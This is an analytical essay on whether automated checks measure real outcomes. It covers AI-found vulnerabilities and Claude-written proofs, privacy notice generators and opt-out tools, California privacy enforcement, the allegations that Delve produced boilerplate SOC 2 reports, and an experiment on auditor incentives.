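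The quality of the findings is also in dispute. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the reviewed findings were real, but only 17% of everything the models found had been reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Both results can be right, because Anthropic sends many findings to maintainers without an outside review. The models also tend to overrate severity. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, compared with 51.3% for maintainers.

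Each report takes a maintainer's time, whether or not it is correct. Anthropic says human review limits its own pace, and the maintainers, many of them volunteers, face the same limit. A model that finds twice as many possible flaws may therefore not lead to any more patches.

Anthropic says the number of patches is a slow measure, but more reliable than the number of confirmed flaws. It also cautions that a released patch may not be widely installed. A shop's customers are protected only once the shop installs the patch. Equifax had more than two months to install a patch before the attackers came back.

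### What a proof guarantees

Scanners and analysers look for flaws, and a clean result means only that they didn't find any. Formal verification instead proves that a program has a precisely stated property in every case the statement covers. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote them in a joint project with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs cover the compiled code, which is what a processor runs. This matters because a compiler could introduce an error that isn't in the source code.

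The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. A fuzz test can only try some inputs. Claude turned each test into a general statement and proved it. In simplified form:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the program run on x ends normally.

"Ends normally" means ending without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads structured documents.

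A proof like this is far stronger evidence of the property it proves than a clean scan is. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits. The proofs cover 239 entry points (the places where a test feeds data into a library) on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover other functions in the same libraries or larger inputs. Most web servers use other types of processor, so they run different compiled code from that in the proofs.

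The property itself is also narrow. Suppose a logic bug in a shop's order page shows customers each other's addresses. The program doesn't crash or misuse memory, so it could satisfy a no-crash theorem while exposing everyone's data. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and how to model the system. Their employer sells verification services, but the argument holds regardless.

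A stronger guarantee is possible when someone has already written down what the software should do. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published technical specification. A shop rarely has a comparable specification for privacy. Before anyone could prove that its customers' data is safe from misuse, the owner would have to state exactly who may read each record, under what conditions, and what counts as a leak. Even then, the proof would not rule out an employee with permission to read the records selling them.

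## Do generated privacy notices and opt-out tools match what the software does?

Many small app developers have no lawyer to write a privacy notice, so they use an online generator that asks questions about the app and produces a notice from the answers. The common generators don't analyze the app's code.

App stores mostly check that a privacy notice exists, but a compliant notice must also be accurate, and readers must be able to understand it and act on it.

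### From questionnaire to notice

*Is It a Trap?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined ten privacy notice generators for mobile apps. All ten fill in a template with the developer's answers to a questionnaire. The questionnaire for the most popular product, the App Privacy Policy Generator, has at most nine questions, while Termly's has up to 155.

The answers decide which clauses go into the notice. In simplified form, a template might work like this:

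```text
if the app uses location:
    insert "We collect your location to [purpose]."
if the app sends data to advertisers:
    insert "We share your data with [names]."
otherwise:
    insert "We have not disclosed your data to third parties."
```

Suppose a developer releases a hiking app in March. The app uses the phone's location to show nearby trails and has no ads. The developer answers every question in a privacy notice generator truthfully, and the notice is accurate.

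In June the developer adds BrightAds, an imaginary advertising component written by another company, to earn money from the app. This may take only one line in the project's list of components. Hikers have already given the app permission to use their location, and a component inside the app can use that permission too. BrightAds starts sending each hiker's location to its own servers, but the notice still contains the sentence from March about not disclosing data to third parties.

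The notice is now wrong because the generator relied only on the developer's answers, which are out of date. Nobody lied, and the generator worked as designed. To correct the notice, the developer has to remember to return to the questionnaire and has to know what BrightAds collects. *PrivacyFlash Pro* (Zimmeck, Goldstein and Baraka, 2021) cites earlier research showing that developers often don't know what such components do.

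Some generated notices contradict themselves. Pan and colleagues describe one with a section that gives a condition under which the company sells personal data, while the California section denies any sales in the past 12 months. An automated analysis counted 26 contradictions in 200 notices from generators and 15 in 200 others. With samples of this size, that difference could be chance, and the researchers had made 30 of the generated notices themselves for invented apps.

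### Does the notice exist?

In March 2022, Pan and colleagues collected notices for a random sample of apps on Google Play, the main store for Android phones. Google required developers to provide a link to a privacy notice. The researchers followed the links:

| Result | Apps | Share of all apps |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 15,572 | 15.7% |
| Link led to an unavailable page | 37,150 | 37.5% |
| Notice opened but was nearly empty | 10,375 | 10.5% |
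| Notice of reasonable length opened | 36,097 | 36.4% |
| Total | 99,194 | 100% |

A store that checked only for a link would pass 84% of these apps. More than half of those passes would be wrong, because the link led to an error page or to almost no text. One football app with over 10,000 installs linked to an empty page. A typical user would probably come across fewer dead links than this, because some of the error pages may have been temporary outages and a random sample contains many obscure apps.

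Apple's store had a similar gap. Zimmeck and colleagues recruited 40 iPhone developers with published apps and found that five had no privacy notice. They concluded that Apple seemed to require a link without checking where it led.

Generators can help here because most will host the notice at a permanent address. Pan and colleagues estimate that up to 20.1% of the 46,472 notices they opened came from one of the ten generators. They looked for each generator's name in the notice or its web address, and for notices with very similar wording. Only 4.4% matched on both. The 20.1% figure is an upper bound, partly because a developer who copied another app's notice would also match on wording.

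### Is it accurate?

Pan and colleagues compared the generated notices with lists of requirements from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and Brazil's data protection law. They also checked whether each generator asked about the nine groups of phone permissions that Android treats as dangerous, such as access to the camera or location. For apps that used certain generators, they measured how many of the permissions declared on the app's Google Play page also appeared in its notice.

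| Generator | GDPR requirements met, of 8 | CCPA requirements met, of 18 | Permissions it asks about, of 9 | Declared permissions that the notices mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App Privacy Policy Generator | 3 | 3 | 0 | Not in the comparison |
| TermsFeed | 8 | 16 | 3 | 26% |
| iubenda | 8 | 14 | 9 | 16% |
| Termly | 8 | 15 | 9 | 60% |

The App Privacy Policy Generator accounts for 72.7% of the notices that Pan and colleagues attributed to a generator. It is free, needs no registration and doesn't claim that its notices comply with these laws. Developers seem to prefer a short form to a thorough one.

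The last column shows two ways a permission can be left out of a privacy notice. TermsFeed's form covers only three of the nine permissions, so many never get into its notices. iubenda's covers all nine, but developers who used it disclosed few of them, perhaps because its menu is harder to use than a questionnaire.

This comparison is between two statements by the same developer, and both could be wrong. Zimmeck and colleagues instead observed what apps did. They found 95 free iPhone apps with notices from popular generators, installed each one, and tapped every button and menu to see which permissions it used. They also decrypted the app's internet traffic to see whether it contacted any of ten advertising and analytics services. These are the numbers of apps with at least one discrepancy, as of May 2020:

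| Generator | Apps | Permission used but not disclosed | Service contacted but not disclosed | Permission disclosed but not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App Privacy Policy Generator | 20 | 7 (35%) | 5 (25%) | 0 |
| iubenda | 20 | 5 (25%) | 6 (30%) | 9 (45%) |
| Termly | 20 | 5 (25%) | 5 (25%) | 14 (70%) |
| TermsFeed and two related sites | 35 | 18 (51%) | 22 (63%) | 2 (6%) |

37% of the apps used a permission that their notice left out, and 40% contacted a service that it didn't name. The 40% figure depends on a strict standard, because some laws only require a notice to give the type of recipient, such as "ad network". The apps also came from search results, not a random sample, but the hiking app's problem was evidently common.

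TermsFeed's results show that a legal checklist is a poor measure of a notice's accuracy. In May 2020 its notices met all eight GDPR requirements, yet they had the most omissions. Over the next eight months, the number of CCPA requirements they met rose from 5 to 16, after Zimmeck and colleagues had reported the gaps to the operator. New template text can add a section on advertising partners to every notice, but the generator still needs information about which partners each app has.

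Pricing may have contributed to the high rate of omissions. TermsFeed charged developers extra for each category of component they disclosed, including advertising, so an honest answer made the notice more expensive. Zimmeck and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it.

Termly's notices had fewer omissions but often listed location for apps that didn't use it. One cause was a clause about "derivative data", which covered location among many other things. Overstating is safer for the developer and probably less harmful to users than an omission. But a notice that listed every possible permission would omit nothing and be useless to anyone choosing between two apps.

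Developers might not do better without a generator. Of 26 existing notices that the recruited developers supplied, 58% left out a permission and 50% left out a component. Zimmeck and colleagues also cite a study of 13,796 Android apps in which up to 42.4% omitted or wrongly described sensitive data flows. Whether people fill in a form or write the text themselves, the problem is that they describe the software from memory.

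### Reading the code

Zimmeck and colleagues built a generator, PrivacyFlash Pro, that analyses an iPhone app's source code before it asks the developer any questions. It adds location to the draft notice only when the project's settings contain the message that asks users for permission and the code loads Apple's location software, creates the object that provides locations, and requests authorisation. It also identifies components from the files that developers' installation tools create, and it has a list of what 300 popular ones are for. The developer then corrects the results and answers the remaining questions.

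The 40 developers tried it on their own apps. It correctly detected 62 uses of permissions, missed 6 and reported none that weren't there. Its precision was therefore 100%, and its recall was 62/68, or 91%. The F-1 score, a common summary of both, is

F-1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.91 ÷ 1.91 ≈ 0.95.

It also found 525 of 526 components. These results probably overstate the tool's accuracy slightly, because the researchers relied on developers to report errors, and developers may not notice a missing permission they didn't know about. In a smaller test without this weakness, the researchers ran ten open-source apps themselves, compared the apps' behaviour with the tool's output, and found no discrepancy.

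PrivacyFlash Pro would probably detect BrightAds if the hiking app's developer ran it again in June. The analysis took 46 seconds on the larger of two apps the researchers timed, so a developer could repeat it before every release. But the tool doesn't cover data that a company passes on from its own servers, or settings that change what a component collects. It also can't determine from the code how long a company keeps data. And the developer can still delete a correct finding before publishing the notice.

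Neither study tested notices written by a language model. A model that works from the developer's description misses whatever the developer leaves out, as a questionnaire does. A model that can read the whole project could in principle find BrightAds, but someone would still have to run it after each change and check what it wrote.

### Can a reader understand it and act on it?

To measure readability, Pan and colleagues used the Flesch reading-ease test, which gives easier texts a higher score, usually between 0 and 100:

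score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The notices from all ten generators scored between 30 and 50 for readability, which means readers need a college education to understand them. Notices for 12 leading apps averaged 46, so the generators aren't unusual in this respect. The App Privacy Policy Generator scored highest of the ten.

The Flesch formula is itself a checker, and an easy one to mislead. Take two sentences of 13 words each:

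- "We may share some of your data with our partners and other firms." (16 syllables)
- "BrightAds, an advertising company, receives your exact location whenever you open the app." (26 syllables)

The vague sentence scores about 90 and the informative one about 24. A developer who edits the hiking app's notice to raise its score could end up removing the name of the company that receives the data.

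Readers also need to know what rights they have. Pan and colleagues checked notices for seven rights that privacy laws give people, such as seeing their data, having it deleted and making a complaint. The notices of all 12 leading apps mentioned all seven, but notices from the App Privacy Policy Generator mentioned none. California's rules also required online notices to follow accessibility standards such as WCAG. Zimmeck and colleagues checked generators against the CCPA in two rounds, and none met this requirement in either, so a blind user could have trouble reading the notices.

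In 2020, Apple responded to long notices by announcing privacy labels, which are short standard summaries on an app's store page. Google later introduced a similar Data Safety section. Labels are quicker to read, but Pan and colleagues warn that the short format may leave out information the law requires. The developer supplies the contents, so the hiking app's label would become wrong in June for the same reason as its notice. A label is probably better than a long notice for comparing apps, if somebody checks it against what the app does.

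### How a site records a refusal and tracks the visitor anyway

Opt-out tools are supposed to change what happens to a visitor's data, so a faulty one can do more direct harm than a bad notice. Most trackers on a website are small scripts, often called tags, that send details of the visit to another company. A consent tool shows a banner, stores the visitor's choice and then has to block the right scripts. An imaginary shop's page might contain these two:

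```html
<script type="text/plain" data-consent="advertising"
        src="https://ads.example/a.js"></script>

<script src="https://ads.example/b.js"></script>
```

The browser doesn't run `a.js` at first because the shop's page labels it as plain text. If the visitor accepts advertising, the consent tool changes the label and the script runs. Someone in the marketing department pasted `b.js` straight into the page, so it runs whatever the visitor chooses. When a visitor clicks "Reject", the tool saves the refusal and keeps blocking `a.js`, but `b.js` still reports the visit. The shop's records show a properly handled refusal, and a checker that looked only for a banner with a working "Reject" button would pass the page.

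Visitors can also opt out automatically by switching on Global Privacy Control in their browser, which then sends a signal with every page request that they don't want their data sold or shared. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) says that a business that sells or shares data must treat such a signal as a valid opt-out, without first demanding more information. The opt-out applies to the browser or device and to any profile linked to it, even one without the person's name.

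According to Kelley Drye's *California AG focuses on contracts, opt-outs, and consumer disclosures in Healthline settlement* (2025), investigators from the California attorney general's office opted out on Healthline, a medical information site, through a link at the bottom of the page, the cookie banner and Global Privacy Control. Afterwards, 82 tags associated with advertising companies still ran. The attorney general alleged that Healthline kept sending advertisers the titles of articles that visitors read. One article on the site was called "Newly Diagnosed with HIV? Important Things to Know". Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million.

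Healthline's privacy notice disclosed that the company used visitors' data for targeted advertising. The attorney general argued that the notice should have been clearer about what advertisers could do with something as intimate as a possible diagnosis. A sentence about targeted advertising can be true without telling a worried reader that another company will receive the title of the page.

### Who is responsible when the tool fails?

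The clearest ruling on reliance on vendors is the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025), which adopted a settlement with the menswear retailer Todd Snyder on 1 May 2025. For 40 days in late 2023, visitors who clicked the cookie preferences link saw a consent banner appear and instantly vanish, according to Privacy Daily's *Menswear Retailer Fine Shows Calif Privacy Agency Looking Beyond Surface Compliance* (2025). The same configuration fault stopped the site from processing Global Privacy Control signals.

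Todd Snyder used privacy tools from outside vendors. In its order, quoted by the law blog Inside Privacy, the agency found that the company had deferred to the tools "without knowing their limitations or validating their operation". The agency reasoned that the company would have known about the fault if it had been monitoring its website. Todd Snyder paid $345,178. The order describes the opt-out as badly configured, which leaves open whether the product itself was defective. The agency didn't need to settle that, because it held the retailer responsible either way.

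This seems fair in Todd Snyder's case. Anyone who clicked the link would have seen the banner disappear, so a test would have taken less than a minute. A second problem was even easier to find. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, customers who wanted to stop the company from selling their data had to submit a photograph of themselves holding an identity document.

Honda configured its OneTrust cookie tool so that visitors could accept advertising cookies in one click but needed two steps to refuse them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Honda Settles With CPPA Over Privacy Violations* (2025) announced a fine of $632,500, which also covered demands for excessive personal information and contracts without the required privacy terms. Honda also had to consult a user experience designer about its opt-out process. This requirement is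 unusual for a privacy case but sensible, because a traffic test can't detect that people struggle to find a button.

Other businesses offered an opt-out that covered only part of their tracking. In February 2026, Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million, then the largest settlement under California's privacy law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney Hit With Record Fine in California Privacy Settlement* (2026). The attorney general alleged that certain opt-out requests did not stop code in Disney's television streaming apps from sending data to advertising partners. The law firm Cooley (2026) quotes the attorney general's position that a business "is engaged in deception" if it labels a tool as an opt-out when the tool doesn't fully opt people out.

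PlayOn Sports, which sells digital tickets for high school sports events, paid a $1.1 million fine. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that, according to the order, a business can't meet its duty by sending people to the advertising industry's opt-out tools. The agency fined PlayOn even though the company had begun to fix its problems before it learned of the investigation.

The California Privacy Protection Agency alleged that FedEx stated in its privacy notice that it didn't sell or share personal information, although it took part in advertising that follows people from site to site (*Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine*, 2026). The agency also alleged that FedEx's web form for privacy requests didn't apply to online trackers, and that the cookie controls meant to deal with the trackers didn't work properly. A customer could have read the notice,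 completed the form and set the controls, and still have had their data passed on.

A week later the agency announced a $1.55 million fine against the car rental company Hertz for ignoring opt-out signals and adding unnecessary steps to the opt-out process. Lara Kehoe Hoffman, the agency's acting deputy director of enforcement, warned that companies cannot ignore people's choices or "shift responsibility to others" (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*, 2026). The businesses that used the tools paid in these California cases, whereas the FTC's order against accessiBe bound an overlay vendor.

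Hertz must now test its opt-outs every quarter, on different browsers and mobile platforms, and on the live site as well as the test version. It must also keep an inventory of its trackers and review each new one before adding it. That review addresses the failure with BrightAds and `b.js`, where someone added a component without anyone checking it against the notice or the consent tool. The clothing retailer Filson received a tougher order and must stop selling data from visitors' devices to advertising companies, or sharing it with them, until it can certify that it complies.

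These cases are settlements, like accessiBe's, and they can't show how common broken opt-outs are, because regulators choose whom to investigate. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board decisions* page lists 12 entries from September 2025 to August 2026, and only four involve the CCPA. *California Privacy Enforcement*, an overview by the law firm InfoLawGroup, does rank opt-outs that don't work as the most common violation. In Bloomberg Government's *California Pushes Companies to Bolster Data Sharing Opt Outs*, Ron De Jesus, a privacy officer at the compliance vendor Transcend, said that regulators would no longer accept "optics compliance theater". Transcend benefits if companies worry about this, but the orders support his claim.

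A browser test measures what happens to the person served more directly than most accessibility or security checkers do. A program can refuse tracking, load the page and record which companies the browser contacts. From January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act will require browsers to offer an easy way to send an opt-out signal, which should make these tests simpler to run. But the tests detect only what leaves the visitor's device. In May 2026, General Motors agreed to a $12.75 million penalty over sharing data from connected vehicles, and a test of its website wouldn't have shown where data already collected from the cars was going.

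## Why do buyers and auditors accept a pass without checking the result?

Todd Snyder could have found that its cookie banner was broken in under a minute, but for 40 days nobody at the company seems to have looked. Carelessness probably explains some cases like this, but an owner who carefully works out the costs may also decide to buy a pass without checking the result.

### The buyer's calculation

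Suppose the owner of an online shop can do nothing for the coming year, subscribe to an accessibility overlay for $490 (accessiBe's standard price), or spend $10,000 on a manual audit and repairs. A lawsuit would cost $25,000. The owner puts the chance of one at 4% if the shop does nothing, 1% with the overlay, and 0.5% after the audit and repairs. The 1% estimate is based on the vendor's promise of protection. All these figures except the subscription price are invented.

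expected cost = price + (chance of a suit × cost of a suit)

| Option | Price | Expected cost of a suit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Overlay | $490 | $250 | $740 |
| Audit and repair | $10,000 | $125 | $10,125 |

Given those beliefs, the overlay is the rational purchase.

Suppose that disabled customers try and fail to place an order 400 times a year, and that each failure costs the customer $40 in wasted time and paying more elsewhere. That comes to $16,000 a year, which is more than the repair would cost. This cost isn't in the table because the customers bear it.

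The owner does lose the profit on those orders. If that profit averages $24 or more per order, the repair pays for itself within the year. But the owner probably can't tell from the shop's records whether a customer was blind and couldn't find the order button or just changed their mind, so the owner may be turning down a good investment without knowing it.

Exposing the overlay as useless doesn't lead this owner to repair the site. If the chance of a suit stays at 4% with the overlay installed, the overlay's total cost is $1,490 and doing nothing becomes the cheapest option. Action against false advertising can therefore save buyers money without making any website more accessible.

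More lawsuits or larger penalties could change the decision. The repair would become cheaper than doing nothing if the yearly chance of a suit against an unrepaired shop rose from 4% to more than 40%. If the chance stayed at 4%, a suit would have to cost about $286,000, which is less than the $345,178 that Todd Snyder paid.

If the vendor were liable for the cost of any lawsuit, the overlay would look even better to the owner, who would pay a flat $490. But the vendor would expect to pay out $1,000 per customer, so it would have to raise the price, improve the product or stop promising protection. At present, terms of service like accessiBe's shift most of this risk back to the buyer by capping the company's liability at a few hundred dollars for a typical customer.

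An outcome-based contract would tie payment to what customers can do. For example, the vendor might get paid only if disabled testers complete nine out of ten trial orders on the website. Such a contract would make it much harder to sell a useless product, but it wouldn't give the website's owner a reason to pay for a good one, so it would work best where a law or a large customer already demands the result.

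Penalties on vendors have been small compared with what they can earn. If all 167,743 customers that accessiBe once advertised had paid the standard price, its sales would have been about $82 million a year, and its $1 million payment to the FTC would equal four to five days of sales. Real sales were probably lower, since that count may include discounted or inactive accounts. The 20-year restriction on its claims may well cost the company more than the payment.

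### When the buyer can't judge what it bought

In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described "credence" qualities, which a buyer can't easily judge even after using a product. A car owner, for instance, may never find out whether a repair was necessary. An overlay is similar for a sighted shop owner, who sees a working page, a new button in the corner and perhaps a report with no errors.

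A year without a lawsuit is weak evidence that the overlay works. Suppose the owner initially thinks it equally likely that the overlay works as promised, with a 1% yearly chance of a suit, or does nothing, leaving the chance at 4%. The chance of five years without a suit is 95% if the overlay works and 82% if it does nothing. Even after five such years, the owner should be only 54% confident that it works, up from 50%.

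Small public bodies may have nobody to investigate further. In a town where the clerk also looks after the website, a subscription that promises compliance is attractive because it takes little time. The US Justice Department gives governments serving fewer than 50,000 people an extra year to meet its web standard, which suggests it expects them to have more difficulty than larger ones. If a town's permit renewal form doesn't work, residents can't renew through another town.

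Companies have a further incentive to buy a pass on SOC 2, the accountant's report on their security controls, because the report brings in business. Fortune's *55% of companies say security risks are at a high* (2024) quotes Christina Cacioppo, head of the compliance software vendor Vanta, arguing that compliance should be a "revenue-driver". If a customer files the report without reading it, the company wins the same contract whether or not the report was prepared carefully.

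### How a SOC 2 report should come about

The company and the auditor write different parts of a SOC 2 report. The company describes its systems and security measures, and its managers sign a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor, an independent licensed accountant, decides how to test each control, records the results and writes the overall opinion. The company may add comments at the end.

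A company with 100 staff laptops might have a control requiring every laptop to encrypt its disk. If the auditor inspects the settings on 25 of them and finds two without encryption, the report should list those two as exceptions, so a customer who reads it learns that the company doesn't always follow the control. Nobody can know what the report should say about this control until the auditor has inspected the laptops.

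Software can legitimately collect the laptops' settings and help the company draft its own description. But if the vendor also writes the auditor's tests and conclusions, it is judging controls it helped put in place. To prevent this, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main body in the United States, requires auditors to be independent.

### The allegations against Delve

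The best-known dispute over this separation involves Delve, an American startup that sells software for SOC 2 and similar audits. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded it in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. They went through the startup accelerator Y Combinator and in July 2025 raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation, according to Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing*.

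In December 2025, an anonymous email warned hundreds of Delve's clients that a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports was open to the public. On 18 March 2026, a former client using the pseudonym DeepDelver published an analysis of those reports (Curry, 2026, *Delve Compliance Scandal Exposes AI Vendor Risk Gaps*). In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) accuses the company of fabricating evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions and relying on audit firms that signed whatever they received.

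DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leaked files and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. The shared sentence doesn't show how similar the rest of each report is, though others have described the 493 reports as nearly identical. It also came from the company's description, where using a vendor's template is legitimate.

The auditors' sections are more damaging. Of the leaked reports, 259 were type 2, meaning that the auditor should have tested whether the controls worked over a period. According to DeepDelver, all 259 stated that one control could not be tested because the company had made no significant changes to people, roles or responsibilities during that period. Even if each company had a 90% chance of a period without such changes, the probability that all 259 did would be

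0.9²⁵⁹ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹²,

or about one in 700 billion, assuming the companies were independent of each other. At 99% each, it would still be only about 7%.

Another control in all 259 reports required the company to have cybersecurity insurance. The stated conclusion was that nobody could test this control because no cyber incidents had occurred, but an auditor could have tested it by asking to see the policy. It looks as if someone pasted this conclusion under the wrong heading and no one noticed in any of the reports.

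However, the leaked documents were drafts, and a draft may contain placeholder text that the auditor later replaces. DeepDelver responds that some drafts already contained the auditor's verdict while the client's own description and signature were still missing. It also compared drafts with the final reports that some clients had published, and found that only the audit firm's digital signature differed. The full set of final reports and the auditors' working papers would settle the matter, but neither is public.

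DeepDelver also describes how clients came to submit evidence of things that never happened. To show that its board had met, a client had to fill in a form with the attendees, date and minutes, but the form already contained full minutes covering budgets, risk and security. DeepDelver's employer submitted them for a meeting that never took place. It also adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because correcting them would have taken about a week. DeepDelver alleges that Delve itself marked training as complete for some employees who had done none.

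On this account, the client was partly responsible too. DeepDelver admits that the client sent its customers false answers about its security and kept quiet to protect its sales. This admission makes the account more believable in one respect, since the writer had little to gain from it. It also shows why buyers may not complain about such a product while it helps them win contracts.

The price should perhaps have been a warning. Delve first asked DeepDelver's employer for $15,000 and eventually agreed to $6,000, including a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the full $6,000 went to the test, that would be only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the employer got an automated scan instead.

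### Delve's answer

Delve denies faking anything. In Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company answered the main allegations, and parts of its reply help to separate what is in dispute from what isn't:

| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer | What Delve accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Delve writes the auditors' conclusions | Licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue the final reports | Customers receive a draft report before the auditors test |
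| Nearly all reports share the same text | Standard controls lead to similar wording, and auditors supply the templates | Overlap between reports is expected |
| Clients submit invented evidence | Templates are starting points, and customers must review and edit them | Delve supplies templates for board minutes, policies and forms |
| Only 14 integrations collect data automatically | Delve supports more than 120 "automated integrations and subservices" | No fixed number of manual ones |

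Both sides therefore agree about who should write the conclusions but disagree about who wrote them. Delve didn't say in its reply whether its drafts already contained test results, which is the most important question.

About two weeks later, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve offered free repeat audits and penetration tests, dropped audit firms that didn't meet its standards and halted "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". None of this is an admission of fraud, and a company might offer new audits just to reassure customers. Still, it is hard to see why Delve would have to drop audit firms and halt that automation if the original process had worked as Delve described.

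Kaushik also accused an attacker of buying Delve under false pretences and stealing the company's audit-tracking spreadsheet. In December he had told customers that human error made it public. Both accounts could be true if someone deliberately downloaded a file that Delve had left exposed. How the spreadsheet got out matters little to whether its contents show what DeepDelver claims. Kaushik confirmed that it was genuine by calling it Delve's own.

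### What investors and customers did

Y Combinator cut ties with Delve in early April. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, cited a breakdown of trust, according to Hills in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Kocalar described the split as "parting ways". Insight Partners, which led the 2025 investment, briefly took its article about the deal offline, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. WeMoral sells whistleblowing software, so it has an interest in the story.

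Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x as clients that announced they were moving to rival platforms. Lovable has said it is not a Delve customer, according to Infinity Compliance, though it may have been one earlier.

Scape, another Delve customer, reassured its own customers in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls exist independently of Delve and that the question is whether Delve properly verified them. The first point is fair, because a company with a worthless report can still have good security. But verifying the controls was the auditor's job. If Scape's wording reflects how it understood the service, it treated Delve, a software vendor, as the auditor, which is the confusion that the independence rules exist to prevent.

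The people whose records these companies hold have had little part in the dispute, except possibly in the case of Mercor, an AI recruiting company that suffered a large data breach in March 2026. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* notes a reported link to a flaw in LiteLLM, an open-source program from the company Berrie AI. According to an article on corrmag, one of the resulting lawsuits names Delve as a defendant because Delve had certified Berrie's compliance. Even if the certification was worthless, the plaintiffs may struggle to show that a proper one would have prevented the breach, because a SOC 2 auditor tests a company's controls and doesn't search its code for flaws.

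As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the allegations, and no regulator appears to have announced a case against Delve. The spreadsheet was real, Y Combinator cut ties with Delve, and Delve changed its audit process. The claim that auditors signed reports without testing anything is still only an allegation, although the repeated conclusions make it hard to believe that someone examined each company separately.

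Companies that relied on Delve may themselves be liable if their certifications turn out to be flawed, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out. They were also badly placed to notice flaws, because SOC 2 reports are confidential and a client sees only its own and perhaps a few from suppliers. A statement that nobody changed roles in three months looks plausible in one report but absurd when it appears in 259. WeMoral reports that the AICPA's peer review body, which oversees how accountants check each other's work, has told reviewers to look for identical testing across different clients. That would catch copied conclusions without another leak.

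### What automation can do well

Compliance software can save a lot of work without interfering with the auditor's conclusions. DeepDelver estimates that each employee spent half an hour securing a laptop and taking screenshots to prove it, which adds up to 50 hours at a company with 100 employees. A program connected to the laptops could read the same settings in minutes, repeat the check every day and cover every laptop instead of a sample. It would also give the auditor better evidence, since a screenshot goes out of date as soon as someone changes the setting.

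Much of DeepDelver's complaint is that Delve automated too little of this. The writer wanted software that collected real data but got forms with the answers already filled in.

Standard templates are also defensible. Two companies that promise to encrypt their laptops can use the same wording for the control, and an auditor can use the same test for both. Rewriting each description to look original would add cost without protecting anyone. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the results, which depend on what the auditor finds at each company. Across hundreds of companies, some laptops will be unencrypted and some employees will have missed their training.

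Demand for these products has survived the scandal. Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026) reports that 88% of the customers of Greenboard, an AI compliance startup, drop several older products after switching to it. That suggests buyers find it convenient, but a better test of any such product would be how often it finds a missing control that the company then adds.

### Changing who pays the auditor

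The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required highly polluting plants to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the environmental regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

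Their experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 with the old one. Under the new system, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer choose.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
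- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in factory smoke, when 59% actually did. So out of every 100 plants, 93 passed, and at least 52 of those passes were false. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were picking numbers that would pass.

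Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so it's unlikely that incompetence or poor equipment was the main cause of the old results.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. In an independent survey at the end, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. This reduction was modest compared with the usual differences between plants, and it came mostly from the heaviest polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator. But it is a real outcome, because the survey measured what the plants released into the air separately from what auditors reported.

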